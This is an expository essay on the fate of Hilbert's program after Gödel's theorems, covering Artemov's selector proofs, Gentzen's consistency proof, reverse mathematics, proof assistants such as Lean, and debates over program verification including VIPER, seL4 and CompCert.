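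Some logicians hold that the first theorem alone defeated Hilbert's program. Craig Smoryński argued in 1977 that the program required finitary mathematics to prove every real statement that ideal mathematics proves. That requirement fails for the sentence G for a system of finitary mathematics, which ideal mathematics proves and finitary mathematics does not. Raatikainen agrees, and quotes Hilbert's demand for finite processes with "precisely the same results" as the infinite ones.

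This depends on what counts as a real statement. Zach reads Hilbert's papers of the 1920s as counting only statements that a calculation can settle. On that reading, G is not a real statement, because it is a general claim about all numbers. Zach also finds that Hilbert never clearly aimed to recover general statements in this way. The case based on the second theorem is safer because Hilbert undoubtedly wanted a consistency proof.

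### The missing definition of finitary reasoning

Church and Turing could prove that no decision procedure exists because they had first defined exactly what a procedure is. Nobody did the same for finitary reasoning. Hilbert only gave examples of acceptable methods, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. So there is no theorem that finitary consistency proofs are impossible. Gödel's second theorem is about formal systems, and applying it to Hilbert's program requires the further premise that the system in question can reproduce all finitary reasoning.

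Philosophers have since proposed several definitions. William Tait identifies finitary reasoning with primitive recursive arithmetic. In that system one defines functions step by step, as one defines multiplication by repeated addition, and uses induction only for statements without "for all" or "there is". Charles Parsons thinks that even this is too generous, because raising one number to the power of another already goes beyond what people can grasp intuitively. Georg Kreisel's definition is wider, and admits every function that Peano arithmetic can prove to be well defined. (Peano arithmetic is the standard formal system for the whole numbers, with addition, multiplication and full induction.)

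These definitions differ a good deal, but none of them includes a method that would prove Peano arithmetic consistent. Bernays thought that formal arithmetic could reproduce all the finitary methods used up to that time, and since about 1934 almost everyone has accepted this. The premise therefore has strong support, but unlike the theorem, it is a judgment based on examples about a concept that Hilbert left vague, and a new example could in principle overturn it.

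### Why a system's proof of its own consistency is no evidence

Even without Gödel's second theorem, a system's proof of its own consistency would be no reason to trust the system, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency. The theorem, which people often summarize as saying that mathematics cannot certify itself, gives a reason to distrust any system that produces such a proof. Where the theorem's conditions hold, only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency.

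Hilbert wanted to use the finitary part of mathematics to prove the rest consistent, rather than have a system prove its own consistency. Such a proof would have been informative because even Brouwer and Weyl trusted finitary mathematics. Gödel's second theorem rules it out, because a system can prove everything that any part of it can. If the whole system cannot prove its own consistency, no part of it can prove the whole consistent. Consistency proofs that use assumptions the system itself cannot prove remained possible, and Gerhard Gentzen gave one for arithmetic in 1936.

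### Hilbert's and Detlefsen's replies

In the preface to the first volume of *Grundlagen der Mathematik* (1934), which appeared under his name and Bernays's but was Bernays's work, Hilbert replied that Gödel's result showed only that one must "exploit the finitary standpoint in a sharper way" for the more ambitious proofs (translation from Artemov's 2024 paper, *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*). This was a legitimate position, and much the same as Gödel's in 1931. But nobody has found a method that is both clearly finitary in the 1920s sense and strong enough for those proofs. The candidates since then have extended the finitary standpoint, and someone with Brouwer's or Weyl's doubts could ask what justifies the extension.

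Hilbert himself proposed one candidate in 1931, a rule by which one may assert "every number has the property A" once a finitary argument has shown that each numerical instance is correct. With this rule, a machine can no longer recognize all the axioms, so Gödel's theorems might not apply. The philosopher Michael Detlefsen later took up a version of this idea, but Aleksandar Ignjatović raised serious doubts about whether the rule was acceptable from a finitary standpoint.

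Detlefsen also argued that Hilbert only needed to secure the useful part of ideal mathematics, meaning proofs that people can follow and that are simpler than any finitary proof of the same result. This part might not contain enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorems to apply. That may be so, but securing only this part would be a much smaller achievement than the one Hilbert announced.

His best-known argument is that the second theorem shows only that S does not prove the particular sentence ¬□(0 = 1), and some other sentence might express consistency equally well. Some candidates are provable, and the simplest goes back to Rosser. Suppose we count a derivation of A as a proof only if no derivation with a smaller code ends in ¬A. S has a derivation of 0 ≠ 1, with some code k. Any derivation of 0 = 1 with a code above k therefore does not count, and S can check the smaller codes one by one.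 So S proves that 0 = 1 has no proof in Rosser's sense.

Raatikainen replies that even primitive recursive arithmetic proves the Rosser consistency of Frege's system, which Russell had shown to be contradictory, so such a proof is useless for securing mathematics. Besides, Hilbert wanted to justify the ordinary laws of logic mathematicians use, and mathematicians do not normally check all shorter derivations before accepting a proof. Raatikainen allows that Detlefsen may mainly have wanted to show how incomplete our understanding of the matter still is, and he agrees with that more modest point.

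### Artemov's proof of consistency as a series

The logician Sergei Artemov makes a more radical claim. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, maintains that Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency after all, once one states consistency as Hilbert understood it. In his view, consistency is not one sentence about all numbers but an endless series:

- 0 does not code a derivation of 0 = 1.
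- 1 does not code a derivation of 0 = 1.
- 2 does not code a derivation of 0 = 1, and so on.

Artemov calls a proof of such a series a selector proof. It consists of a computable function, the selector, that produces a derivation of the nth sentence for each number n, and a single proof in Peano arithmetic that the function always succeeds. He gives examples to show that mathematicians have long relied on such proofs without naming them. One is the usual proof that the product of two polynomials is a polynomial, because it gives a method for calculating the product of any pair.

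To prove the consistency of arithmetic, the selector takes any derivation and measures the complexity of its formulas. No formula of arithmetic can define truth for all arithmetical sentences, but for each level of complexity there is one that defines truth up to that level. Using this formula, Peano arithmetic proves that every line of the derivation is true. Since 0 = 1 is not true, the derivation does not end in 0 = 1. The definition of truth depends on the derivation, so these proofs do not combine into a single proof that no derivation ends in 0 = 1, and there is no conflict with Gödel's second theorem.

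Artemov considers the general sentence too strong. The axioms of Peano arithmetic also hold in structures that contain objects other than 0, 1, 2 and so on, which the axioms do not distinguish from numbers. In some of these structures, one of the extra objects satisfies the formula for being the code of a derivation of 0 = 1. This makes the general sentence unprovable, but no such object corresponds to a derivation that anyone could write down.

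Logicians accept the mathematics but dispute what it means. Chow (2019) remarked in *Forward*, a message to a logicians' mailing list, that this kind of result had been known for a long time, since arithmetic can prove the consistency of arbitrarily large fragments of itself. The philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck raised a more damaging objection on the same list. For any theory that contains basic arithmetic, including Peano arithmetic with 0 = 1 added as an axiom, even a weak arithmetic proves that the theory proves every sentence in its series. Artemov (2019) replied in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* that Heck had analyzed a notion that Artemov's paper had mentioned only to reject.

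The difficulty returns when we ask for an explicit selector. Grobner describes one that works by cases. If n does not code a derivation of 0 = 1, the selector turns the calculation showing this into a formal proof. If n does code one, the selector uses that contradiction to derive whatever is needed, including the false statement that n does not code one. Peano arithmetic can prove that this selector always succeeds, but an inconsistent system could prove this too, so the formal proof alone has the same defect as any other self-certificate.

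Artemov accepts this but also requires a genuine mathematical argument behind the formal proof, one that would fail if arithmetic were inconsistent. On his account, the formal version only confirms that the argument uses no outside assumptions. He adds, fairly, that defenders of the usual view also rely on informal judgment when they reject Rosser's version of consistency. But then the informal argument has to convince us, and it depends on the axioms of arithmetic being true. Somebody who doubted them would learn only that Peano arithmetic proves, for each n, that n does not code a contradiction. To conclude that no n does, they would have to trust what Peano arithmetic proves, and whether to trust those proofs was the original question.

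Artemov also concludes that logic does not prevent AI systems from verifying themselves, but the limits he concedes matter more for Hilbert's purposes. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire each observed that Peano arithmetic cannot give a selector proof for the system formed by adding the sentence ¬□(0 = 1) to its axioms. It also cannot give one for set theory, which contains most of the infinite methods Hilbert wanted to protect.

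## What mathematicians kept from Hilbert's program

In 1936 the German logician Gerhard Gentzen published a proof that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Because of Gödel's second theorem, he had to assume something that Peano arithmetic cannot prove. He needed only one such assumption, that a certain kind of countdown always ends. It resembles the assumption behind Ackermann's proofs of the 1920s.

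### Gentzen's countdown

Ackermann had explained his countdown with pairs of numbers such as (2, 5), whose second number may jump whenever the first one falls. Mathematicians also write this pair as ω·2 + 5. The symbol ω stands for the first infinite ordinal, which comes after 0, 1, 2 and all the other natural numbers. Next come ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and after all of those ω·2. Continuing in this way leads to ω·3, ω², ω³ and eventually ω^ω. We compare two such expressions much as we compare decimal numbers, starting with the highest power, so the following is a descent:

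ω^ω, ω³·2 + ω·7, ω³·2 + ω·6 + 1,000,000, ω³·2 + ω·6 + 999,999, …

The exponents can themselves be expressions of this kind, as in ω^(ω + 1) or ω^(ω^ω). The ordinal ε₀ is the first ordinal after all those we can write this way. Most of these ordinals are infinite, but their expressions are finite strings, and a simple program can use them to determine which of two ordinals is smaller.

Gentzen assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to every derivation in Peano arithmetic and gave a procedure that turns any derivation of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. If arithmetic were inconsistent, repeating this procedure would produce an endless descending sequence of ordinals. So arithmetic is consistent, provided that no computable sequence of ordinals below ε₀ descends forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof Theory* (2018) explains that the rest of the argument needs only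 primitive recursive arithmetic, which Tait identifies with finitary reasoning.

Kurt Schütte's later version of the proof makes it clearer where ε₀ comes from. Proofs often use lemmas that don't appear in their conclusions. Gentzen had shown that any derivation in pure logic can be rewritten without lemmas. Every formula in the rewritten derivation is part of its last line, so the derivation cannot end in a bare contradiction, which has no parts to build it from. The induction axioms of arithmetic block this rewriting, so Schütte replaced them with a rule that infers "every number has the property A" from infinitely many premises, A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on. This turns a derivation into an infinite tree whose height is an ordinal below ω·2. Removing the most complex lemmas can raise the height from α to ω^α, and removing the next most complex ones can raise it again. Since the lemmas in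 a derivation have only finitely many levels of complexity, the final height is at most a finite tower of ω's, and ε₀ is the first ordinal after all such towers.

Zach reports that Gentzen defended his assumption as "indisputable". It is more concrete than what he proved with it, because it concerns only descents that a machine could calculate, while Peano arithmetic allows induction for statements with any number of "for all"s and "there is"s. The proof is therefore not simply circular. But the natural way to show that descents from ω^α end, given that descents from α do, uses induction on a statement containing "for all", and each further level of the tower requires a more complicated statement. Peano arithmetic can prove that descents end for any particular ordinal below ε₀, as Gentzen showed in 1943, but not for all of them at once. The consistency proof thus lets the infinite back in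 "through a back door", as Zach puts it, and people who distrust complicated inductions in arithmetic have much the same reason to distrust Gentzen's assumption.

Anyone who accepted Brouwer's mathematics had an easier route to the same conclusion. Gödel and Gentzen had each found a translation that replaces "A or B" with "not both not-A and not-B", and "some x has A" with "not every x lacks A". If ordinary arithmetic proves a sentence, intuitionistic arithmetic proves its translation. The translation leaves 0 = 1 unchanged, so if ordinary arithmetic were inconsistent, intuitionistic arithmetic would be too. Gödel published his paper in 1933, but Gentzen's did not appear until 1974. Before Gödel's paper, logicians had taken finitary and intuitionistic reasoning to be the same, and the result showed that intuitionistic reasoning is stronger.

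Proof theorists have since analyzed much stronger systems using much larger ordinals. The logician Solomon Feferman complained in 1988 that the results mean less to outsiders as the notations for these ordinals become more complicated.

### How much mathematics needs no new assumption

Mathematicians can also keep the original finitary methods and ask how much of mathematics they secure. The main tool is the conservative extension. A system S that extends a system T is conservative over T for a class of sentences if T already proves every sentence of that class that S proves. S may have a richer language and prove many other things in it. Hilbert wanted ideal mathematics to be conservative over finitary mathematics for real statements. Gödel's theorems rule this out for ideal mathematics as a whole, but not for large parts of it.

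The best-known of these parts is a system called WKL₀, which deals with numbers and infinite sets of numbers. Its main axiom, weak König's lemma, is about mazes in which every step goes left or right and some routes are dead ends. If a maze contains routes of every finite length, then by this axiom it contains an endless route. The axiom is not constructive, because a route that has been open for a million steps may still be a dead end. Some mazes can even be laid out by an algorithm although no algorithm can follow any of their endless routes.

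In the 1970s Harvey Friedman proved that WKL₀ is nevertheless conservative over primitive recursive arithmetic for sentences of the form "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)", where a simple calculation can check R for any given numbers. If WKL₀ proves such a sentence, then there is a function f for which primitive recursive arithmetic proves that R(x, f(x)) holds for every x. Friedman's proof used infinite structures, but in 1985 Wilfried Sieg gave a finitary procedure that converts any WKL₀ proof of such a sentence into a proof in primitive recursive arithmetic.

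*Partial Realizations of Hilbert's Program* (Simpson 1988) lists theorems that can be proved in WKL₀. They include the theorems that ordinary differential equations have solutions, that countable commutative rings have prime ideals, and that a continuous function on a closed rectangle has a maximum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reverse Mathematics* adds Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

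Reverse mathematics is the study of which axioms a theorem needs. Mathematicians show that a theorem needs an axiom by deriving the axiom from the theorem, using only a weak base system. For example, the textbook proof of a theorem about differential equations uses the Ascoli lemma, which implies an axiom that WKL₀ lacks. Simpson tried to derive that axiom from the theorem itself and failed. He then found a harder proof of the theorem inside WKL₀ and showed that the theorem implies weak König's lemma, so weak König's lemma is exactly the axiom the theorem needs.

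Simpson estimated that "at least 85%" of existing mathematics can be formalized in WKL₀ or in stronger systems that are also conservative over primitive recursive arithmetic for these sentences. This figure was an expert's guess. WKL₀ cannot prove some standard results, such as the theorem that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence. Feferman (1997) conjectured in *Scientifically applicable mathematics in weak systems* that all or almost all of the mathematics used in science can be formalized in a system he called W. But W is conservative over Peano arithmetic, so relying on W requires trusting Peano arithmetic, which goes beyond finitary reasoning. For this reason Simpson does not count Feferman's work, or Gentzen's, as a contribution to Hilbert's program.

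It is less clear that these reductions do what Hilbert wanted. John Burgess pointed out that a strict finitist can follow Sieg's procedure only as a way of turning strings of one formal system into strings of another. The finitist can check and accept each resulting proof, but accepting in advance that all of them will be correct would require trusting primitive recursive arithmetic as a whole. That means accepting that it is consistent, which primitive recursive arithmetic cannot prove. So the reduction justifies theorems one at a time, whereas Hilbert wanted to justify them all at once. Checking each theorem would also be laborious, because some proofs become super-exponentially longer when one restricts induction to finitary statements.

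Hofweber (2000), in *Proof-Theoretic Reduction as a Philosopher's Tool*, doubts that even a complete success would have settled much. A conservativity result shows that mathematicians *can* use the theory of real numbers as a mere tool for proving finitary statements, but not that the theory *is* such a tool, and mathematicians did not develop it for that purpose. This seems right, so we can learn little from the reductions about whether infinite sets exist or what statements about them mean. Simpson makes a narrower claim. He grants that a reduction does not make proofs that use infinite objects more reliable as formal derivations, but argues that it shows that their finitary conclusions are true of the real world. The theorems support him on that point, at least for people who already trust primitive recursive arithmetic.

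### Extracting bounds from proofs

In the 1950s Georg Kreisel proposed a use for Hilbert's methods that does not depend on doubts about mathematics. He asked what we learn from a proof beyond the fact that its theorem is true. Methods for removing the infinite from a proof can also extract numerical information that is implicit in the proof.

By a basic theorem, a sequence of numbers that starts at 1 or below, never rises and never becomes negative converges to a limit. How far along the sequence we must go before all later changes total at most 1/10 depends on the sequence, since one might stay at 1 for a million terms and then drop to 0. In 1949 Ernst Specker constructed a computable sequence of this kind for which no algorithm can compute how far is far enough for every degree of precision.

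Kreisel's approach was to look for a bound on how long an objection to the theorem could survive. To deny that the sequence settles down to within 1/10, someone would have to name, for each position n, a later position by which the sequence has fallen by more than 1/10. Suppose they always name position 2n + 1. Starting from 0, this gives the positions

0, 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63, 127, 255, 511, 1023.

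There are ten stretches between neighboring positions. If the sequence fell by more than 1/10 on each of them, it would fall by more than 1 in total, which is impossible. The objection therefore fails at some n no greater than 511, whichever sequence we started with. If the objector replaces 2n + 1 with another rule g, where g(n) is always greater than n, the bound is g applied nine times to 0. This form of the theorem still implies convergence, because if a sequence did not converge, then at some degree of precision there would be an objection that never fails.

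In this example one can find the bound by hand. Since the 1990s, Ulrich Kohlenbach has developed general theorems that specify in advance which proofs must yield such bounds, including many that use weak König's lemma. His main tool is a translation that Gödel published in 1958 to prove arithmetic consistent. Kohlenbach and others have used this approach, known as proof mining, to obtain new estimates in approximation theory, optimization and the study of fixed points. Some of the bounds are far too large for practical use, but they are explicit and often do not depend on details that seemed to matter.

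### Decidable theories and automatic solvers

Church and Turing had shown that no algorithm decides all of arithmetic, but algorithms for parts of it already existed. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger, a student of Tarski's in Warsaw, found one for arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. His method removes the quantifiers "for all" and "there is" one at a time until only a calculation remains.

For example, can one pay every whole amount from 8 upward with coins worth 3 and 5? In symbols, the question is whether for every x ≥ 8 there are y and z with x = 3y + 5z. We first remove y, which leaves the condition that 5z is at most x and that 3 divides x − 5z. Lowering z by 3 does not affect either part, so we only need to try z = 0, 1 and 2. The condition becomes:

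- 3 divides x, or
- x is at least 5 and 3 divides x − 5, or
- x is at least 10 and 3 divides x − 10.

From 10 onward, whether x satisfies the condition depends only on the remainder when we divide x by 3, so we need to check just 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. All five satisfy it, so the answer is yes.

Tarski's procedure for the real numbers works similarly and also allows multiplication. It replaces "there is an x with x² + bx + c = 0" with the condition b² ≥ 4c, which does not contain x, and it finds such a condition for every formula built from polynomial equations and inequalities.

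Both procedures can be extremely slow. Martin Davis programmed Presburger's procedure in 1954 for the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and later joked that its great triumph was to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. In 1974 Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that every algorithm for deciding Presburger's arithmetic needs, for the worst formulas, a number of steps that grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

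The questions that come up when people check programs are usually much easier. Suppose a program reads entry i + 1 of a table with entries numbered 0 to 99, at a point where 0 ≤ i, i < n and n ≤ 99. To check that the program never reads past the end, a solver searches for whole numbers i and n that satisfy these conditions together with i + 1 > 99. No such numbers exist, because i < n and n ≤ 99 mean that i is at most 98, so the read is safe. If there were a solution, the solver would return it as an example of the error.

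In the late 1970s Greg Nelson and Derek Oppen showed how to combine separate decision procedures, for instance one for arithmetic and one for tables. Modern solvers add a fast search for ways to make a formula's combination of "and"s, "or"s and "not"s true. Z3, which Leonardo de Moura and Nikolaj Bjørner released at Microsoft in 2008, is among the most widely used. Again, no general algorithm exists for problems that multiply unknown whole numbers by each other, and on these a solver may return "unknown" or run without stopping.

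### From LCF to Lean

The first step of Hilbert's plan, writing mathematics in a formal language, survived Gödel's theorems but was too laborious without computers. In *Proof Theory*, Avigad (2017) describes Hilbert's view of mathematics as reasoning governed by "precise linguistic norms" and notes that this view now has applications in computer science. The most direct application is proof assistants, which help people write formal proofs and then check them.

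The British computer scientist Robin Milner built a proof assistant called LCF at Stanford in 1972. It stored every step of a proof, so it tended to run out of memory. In Edinburgh he designed a successor with its own programming language, ML, in which "theorem" was a special type of data. Only a few basic functions, one for each axiom or rule, could create an object of this type. Users could write search programs of any complexity, but these programs could produce a theorem only by calling the basic functions. The system therefore no longer had to store the proofs, and a mistake in a search program could waste time but not produce a false theorem. Users now had to trust only the basic functions and whatever was needed to run them. The later proof assistants HOL and Isabelle adopted this design. Coq and Lean instead build a complete proof as a piece of data, which a small kernel checks.

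The QED manifesto, published by an anonymous group of researchers in 1994, called for a single computer system containing all important mathematical knowledge, with machine-checked proofs. Because mathematicians disagree about foundations, it suggested a very weak common logic, such as primitive recursive arithmetic, in which everybody could at least agree that a given statement follows from given axioms. The project lapsed after two workshops for practical reasons, not because any theorem ruled it out. Freek Wiedijk, who reviewed its failure in 2007, blamed the small number of people working on formalization and the fact that formal proofs looked so unlike ordinary mathematics. Formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a week, and few mathematicians saw any benefit in doing so.

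The libraries grew anyway, in several incompatible systems and often around one difficult theorem. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-color theorem in Coq in 2004. In 2012, after six years of work, he and his team completed a formal proof of the odd order theorem, a landmark of group theory. Thomas Hales had proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, in 1998. The referees reported that they were 99 percent certain of the proof but could not check everything, so Hales turned to formalization. He and his collaborators completed a formal proof in 2014.

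De Moura began developing Lean in 2013. In 2017 its users started mathlib, a shared library that is much closer to what the manifesto had imagined. In December 2020 Peter Scholze, one of the leading mathematicians of his generation, asked for a formal check of one of his theorems because he was not completely sure of the proof. Johan Commelin and others finished the check in July 2022. Bernays had been in a similar position with Ackermann's proof in 1927, when the only way to check it was to read it again.

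By 2025 mathlib contained more than 200,000 theorems. Its users have largely carried out the first half of Hilbert's plan for the mathematics it covers, but have given up the second. In 2019 Mario Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent if ordinary set theory remains consistent when one adds axioms for infinite sets so large that set theory alone cannot prove they exist. This assumption is far stronger than Gentzen's. Most users accept it because mathematicians have worked with such axioms for decades without finding a contradiction, which is the kind of evidence Hilbert hoped to replace with a proof.

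## Proving computer programs correct, from the 1979 dispute to seL4

Robin Milner built LCF to reason about programs, and many people have used its descendants to verify software and chips rather than mathematics. Hilbert wanted proofs only about strings of symbols, but someone who proves a program correct means to rely on the result when a physical machine runs the program. Program verification is therefore the nearest precedent for safety proofs about AI systems.

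The idea of proving programs correct is about as old as the computer. In *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, McCarthy (1989) traces it to Turing and von Neumann, who each proved a small program correct. Robert Floyd published a general form of their method in 1967, and two years later C. A. R. Hoare turned it into a system of axioms and rules.

### A Hoare triple and a three-line program

The basic statement of Hoare's logic is the Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}. It means that if P is true before the program C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. P and Q together are the specification.

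The following program exchanges the values of x and y without using a third variable. The sign := gives the variable on its left the value of the expression on its right.

1. x := x + y
2. y := x − y
3. x := x − y

If a and b are the starting values, we have to prove this triple:

{x = a and y = b} lines 1 to 3 {x = b and y = a}

The rule for assignments is that Q is true after x := e if Q was true before it with e written in place of x. For example, x is 7 after x := x + 1 if x + 1 was 7 before. It is easiest to start from the end of the program and work backwards:

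- After line 3 we need x = b and y = a, so before line 3 we need x − y = b and y = a.
- Writing x − y in place of y, before line 2 we need x − (x − y) = b and x − y = a. This simplifies to y = b and x − y = a.
- Writing x + y in place of x, before line 1 we need y = b and (x + y) − y = a. This simplifies to y = b and x = a.

The last line is exactly what the triple assumes at the start, so the proof is complete for every pair of numbers.

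For a loop, someone also has to find an invariant that each pass preserves. No algorithm can decide whether every triple holds, because {0 = 0} C {0 = 1} holds exactly when C never finishes, and deciding whether C finishes would solve the halting problem. In practice, people supply the invariants, and solvers such as Z3 handle much of the remaining arithmetic.

Even this small proof has a trusted base, and the program can fail without any mistake in the proof if an assumption in that base is false. The assignment rule assumes that x and y are separate places in memory. If a larger program uses the three lines to exchange a table entry with itself, x and y are the same place, and an entry of 5 becomes 10, then 0, and stays 0. The proof also assumes that numbers can be as large as we like. Some processors replace any result that is too large with the largest number they can hold. If that number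 is 127 and we start with 100 and 50, line 1 produces 127 instead of 150, line 2 produces 77 and line 3 produces 50, so y is 77 when it should be 100.

### De Millo, Lipton and Perlis on proofs that nobody reads

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) predicted that program verification was "bound to fail". They began with a view of mathematics they attributed to Hilbert and Russell, in which every proof reduces to small formal steps. They thought *Principia Mathematica* had both established this view and discredited it, by showing that the reduction was possible in principle but hopeless in practice.

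On their account, mathematicians come to trust a theorem through what other mathematicians do with it. Someone with a new proof explains it to colleagues and, if they are interested, writes it up for referees. Readers put it in their own words, generalize it and use it in other fields. Mathematicians find errors along the way, though sometimes slowly. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-color theorem was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

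They argued that nobody would do any of this with the proof of a program, because such proofs are long, shallow and dull. As an example, they printed part of a proof about a Fourier transform program. They also imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier, gets back a 20,000-line proof with the message "VERIFIED", and has to accept it on blind faith. They did not expect this to happen, because they thought every large program has faults and the message would always be "NOT VERIFIED". If it did happen, they feared that designers would stop building in safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verified programs, had already decided against special provisions for handling errors, since verified programs should not produce any.

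Some of their other arguments do not depend on readers. People's requirements for a program start out informal, so someone has to turn them into a formal specification, and no proof can cover that step. Real specifications are also long and peculiar (the payroll of the French national railroad involved more than 3,000 pay rates), and they keep changing. A proof about one version may not hold for another that differs by a single line. Also, nobody had yet verified a working system.

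Their main argument relies on readers to find errors, but Bernays had gone through Ackermann's second consistency proof repeatedly without finding its flaw.

The journal printed replies in November 1979 as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. One correspondent distinguished coding errors from errors in the specification. This answers part of the complaint, since a proof can rule out coding errors even if it cannot show that the specification is right. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport also replied. In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor*, he said the paper made excellent observations but offered a false choice between sensible engineering without any verification and a view of verification that only its most naive supporters held, though he admitted there had been quite a few of them.

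### Fetzer on proofs about physical machines

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program verification* (1988), arguing that the term covers two things. An algorithm is a logical structure, and one can prove theorems about it. A program running on a computer causes physical events, and only experience can establish how a physical object will behave. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable method for guaranteeing a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility". The processor that turns 150 into 127 illustrates his point.

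In a letter to the journal, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), ten verification researchers called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and objected that nobody in the field had promised an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer replied in the same issue that Hoare and the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had promised such a guarantee. He also suggested that his critics ride on cruise missiles that reprogram themselves in flight, to verify the new programs on the way. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract objects, from relative verification, which applies to physical systems but is not conclusive.

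Despite the insults, the two sides disagreed little about logic. Fetzer denied having called verification useless, and his critics denied having called it infallible. McCarthy, a founder of AI research, also accepted that even after a proof there could be errors in the machine, its manual or the compiler, which translates what programmers write into instructions for the processor. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, gives what seems the right answer, that engineers have to deal with every assumption behind a proof somehow, but not always by formal proof. For instance, they can test a chip, or run two and compare the results.

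A program may also depend on assumptions about the world outside the computer. Smith, who criticized talk of "proven correct" programs before Fetzer did, gave the example of an American early-warning system. In 1960 it reported a Soviet missile attack when its radar had picked up the rising moon. Its designers had not foreseen reflections from the moon, and a proof based on their assumptions would not have prevented the false alarm.

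Both sides of the dispute cited the work of Avra Cohn, a Cambridge researcher. The ten letter writers recommended her technical report on a microprocessor called VIPER as a current reference. Fetzer praised a forthcoming paper in which she discussed the limits of the same project, though he was surprised that she had rejected his analysis.

### VIPER and the word "proof"

VIPER was a simple processor for uses such as shutting down nuclear reactors, where a design error could kill people. Three scientists at a British Ministry of Defence laboratory in Malvern designed it in the 1980s. MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, explains that they planned to link four descriptions of the chip by proof:

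- the effect of each instruction that a programmer can use
- the sequence of steps that carries out each instruction
- a diagram of the chip's main components, with the behavior of each
- the logic gates, in enough detail to control the equipment for making the chip

John Cullyer, who led the team, took three weeks to link the first two descriptions with a pencil-and-paper proof. Cohn then formalized it in HOL, which took six person-months and more than a million inferences. She next built a partial proof for the diagram of components, with more than seven million inferences, but in May 1988 she decided that finishing it would take too much work for a "dwindling research interest". For the logic gates, the designers relied on simulation and case-by-case checks.

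Cohn (1989), in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, was frank about how little the finished part established. The first two descriptions use the same expression for the unit that does arithmetic, so the proof linking them does not show that the chip adds correctly. The top description leaves out what happens when an operator resets the chip. Cohn found minor errors in both descriptions, but none of these appeared in the chips, apparently because the manufacturers had worked from different documents. She also swapped the names of two lines while translating the component diagram into logic, and derived plausible results from the faulty version before she happened to notice.

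By then the chip was on sale, and promotional material described it as the first commercial microprocessor with a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it". Cohn objected that nobody can prove anything about a physical chip, and that no formal proof had reached the level of the logic gates. Even so, *Dependable systems using 'VIPER'* (Kershaw, 1989), written by one of the chip's designers, described a "complete chain of proof" from the gates to the specification. NASA commissioned an outside assessment from two specialists in Texas. Their *Report on the formal specification and partial verification of the VIPER microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991) found insufficient evidence for this claim and accepted only Cohn's proof linking the top two descriptions. Brock and Hunt sent a draft to Cullyer, who repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margin.

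According to Cohn, VIPER's designers understood verification to mean a complete formal proof in an explicit logic, and by that standard they had not finished. MacKenzie reports the view that Brock and Hunt were asking too much, because hardly any mathematical proof is fully formal. That objection has some force against a general definition of proof, but less against the standard the designers had accepted.

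Charter Technologies, a small company that had bought rights to the VIPER technology, sued the ministry in January 1991, alleging that it had misrepresented the chip's capabilities and market. Yet Cohn had found the claim of a proof in Charter's own brochure of December 1987. The ministry denied the allegations, and Charter had to post £75,000 as security for legal costs, according to a newspaper report reprinted in RISKS Digest (1991). The company stopped trading in May and dropped the case, so no court ruled on what counts as a proof.

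Nobody had found a fault in the VIPER chips. They sold badly partly because of the dispute, but also because they were too slow for many uses and required new software. Hansard (1988) records a minister telling Parliament that he expected to see VIPER in critical defense equipment from the early 1990s, but in May 1991 another minister said that none of the ministry's safety-critical systems used it. The only civilian customer was the Australian railways. In 2009 a reader's comment under Schneier (2009), *Proving a Computer Program's Correctness*, still repeated the sales claim, describing VIPER as "proven correct, yes, but practically, almost useless".

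### The seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler

Schneier's post was about seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart and controls what each may do. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Sydney completed a proof that seL4's C code does only what an abstract specification allows. Like VIPER's designers, they worked through an intermediate description, but they proved every step down to the C code.

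The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which is written directly in the processor's instructions. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines of Isabelle. It took about 20 person-years, including about nine for tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel had taken about two. The work uncovered 144 defects that testing had missed. The finished proof also ruled out whole classes of common errors, such as writing past the end of a table.

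The team stated that its proof assumed the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and about 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. In 2013 the team removed the assumption about the compiler for one type of processor by proving that the compiled instructions did the same as the C code.

Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France verified a C compiler, CompCert, by proving in Coq that the compiled program behaves as the original C program does. In 2011 Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and colleagues at the University of Utah reported the results of testing CompCert and ten other C compilers. They generated random programs and looked for cases where the compilers disagreed. Over three years they found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

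The testers found bugs in CompCert too. An early version produced wrong code because of errors in its front end, the part that reads the C program, which the proof did not cover. CompCert also generated an instruction with a number too large for the space available, because the mathematical description of the processor had left out the size limit. After Leroy's group fixed these problems, the testers spent about six years of processor time on CompCert without finding another program it compiled wrongly. They never found a bug in its middle stages, which the proof covered and where the other compilers had many bugs.

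### Attacks on aircraft and bugs in distributed systems

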